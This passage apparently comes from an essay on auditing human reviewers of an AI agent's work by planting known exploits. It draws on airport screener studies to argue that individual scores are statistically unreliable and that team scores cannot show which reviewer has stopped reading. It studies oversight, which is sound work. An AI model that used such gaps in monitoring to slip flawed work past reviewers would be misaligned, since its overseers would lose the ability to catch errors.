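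Individual scores are also less informative than they look. With 50 planted images per screener, Buser and colleagues estimated the score's reliability at 0.43, so more than half of the variation between screeners was due to chance. An engineer who sees a dozen planted exploits a month would need nearly eight months to reach the 93 images that gave a moderately reliable score at the airport, and the agent may have changed several times by then. A team score requires fewer planted errors per person and gives individuals little reason to game it, but it can't show which reviewer has stopped reading.
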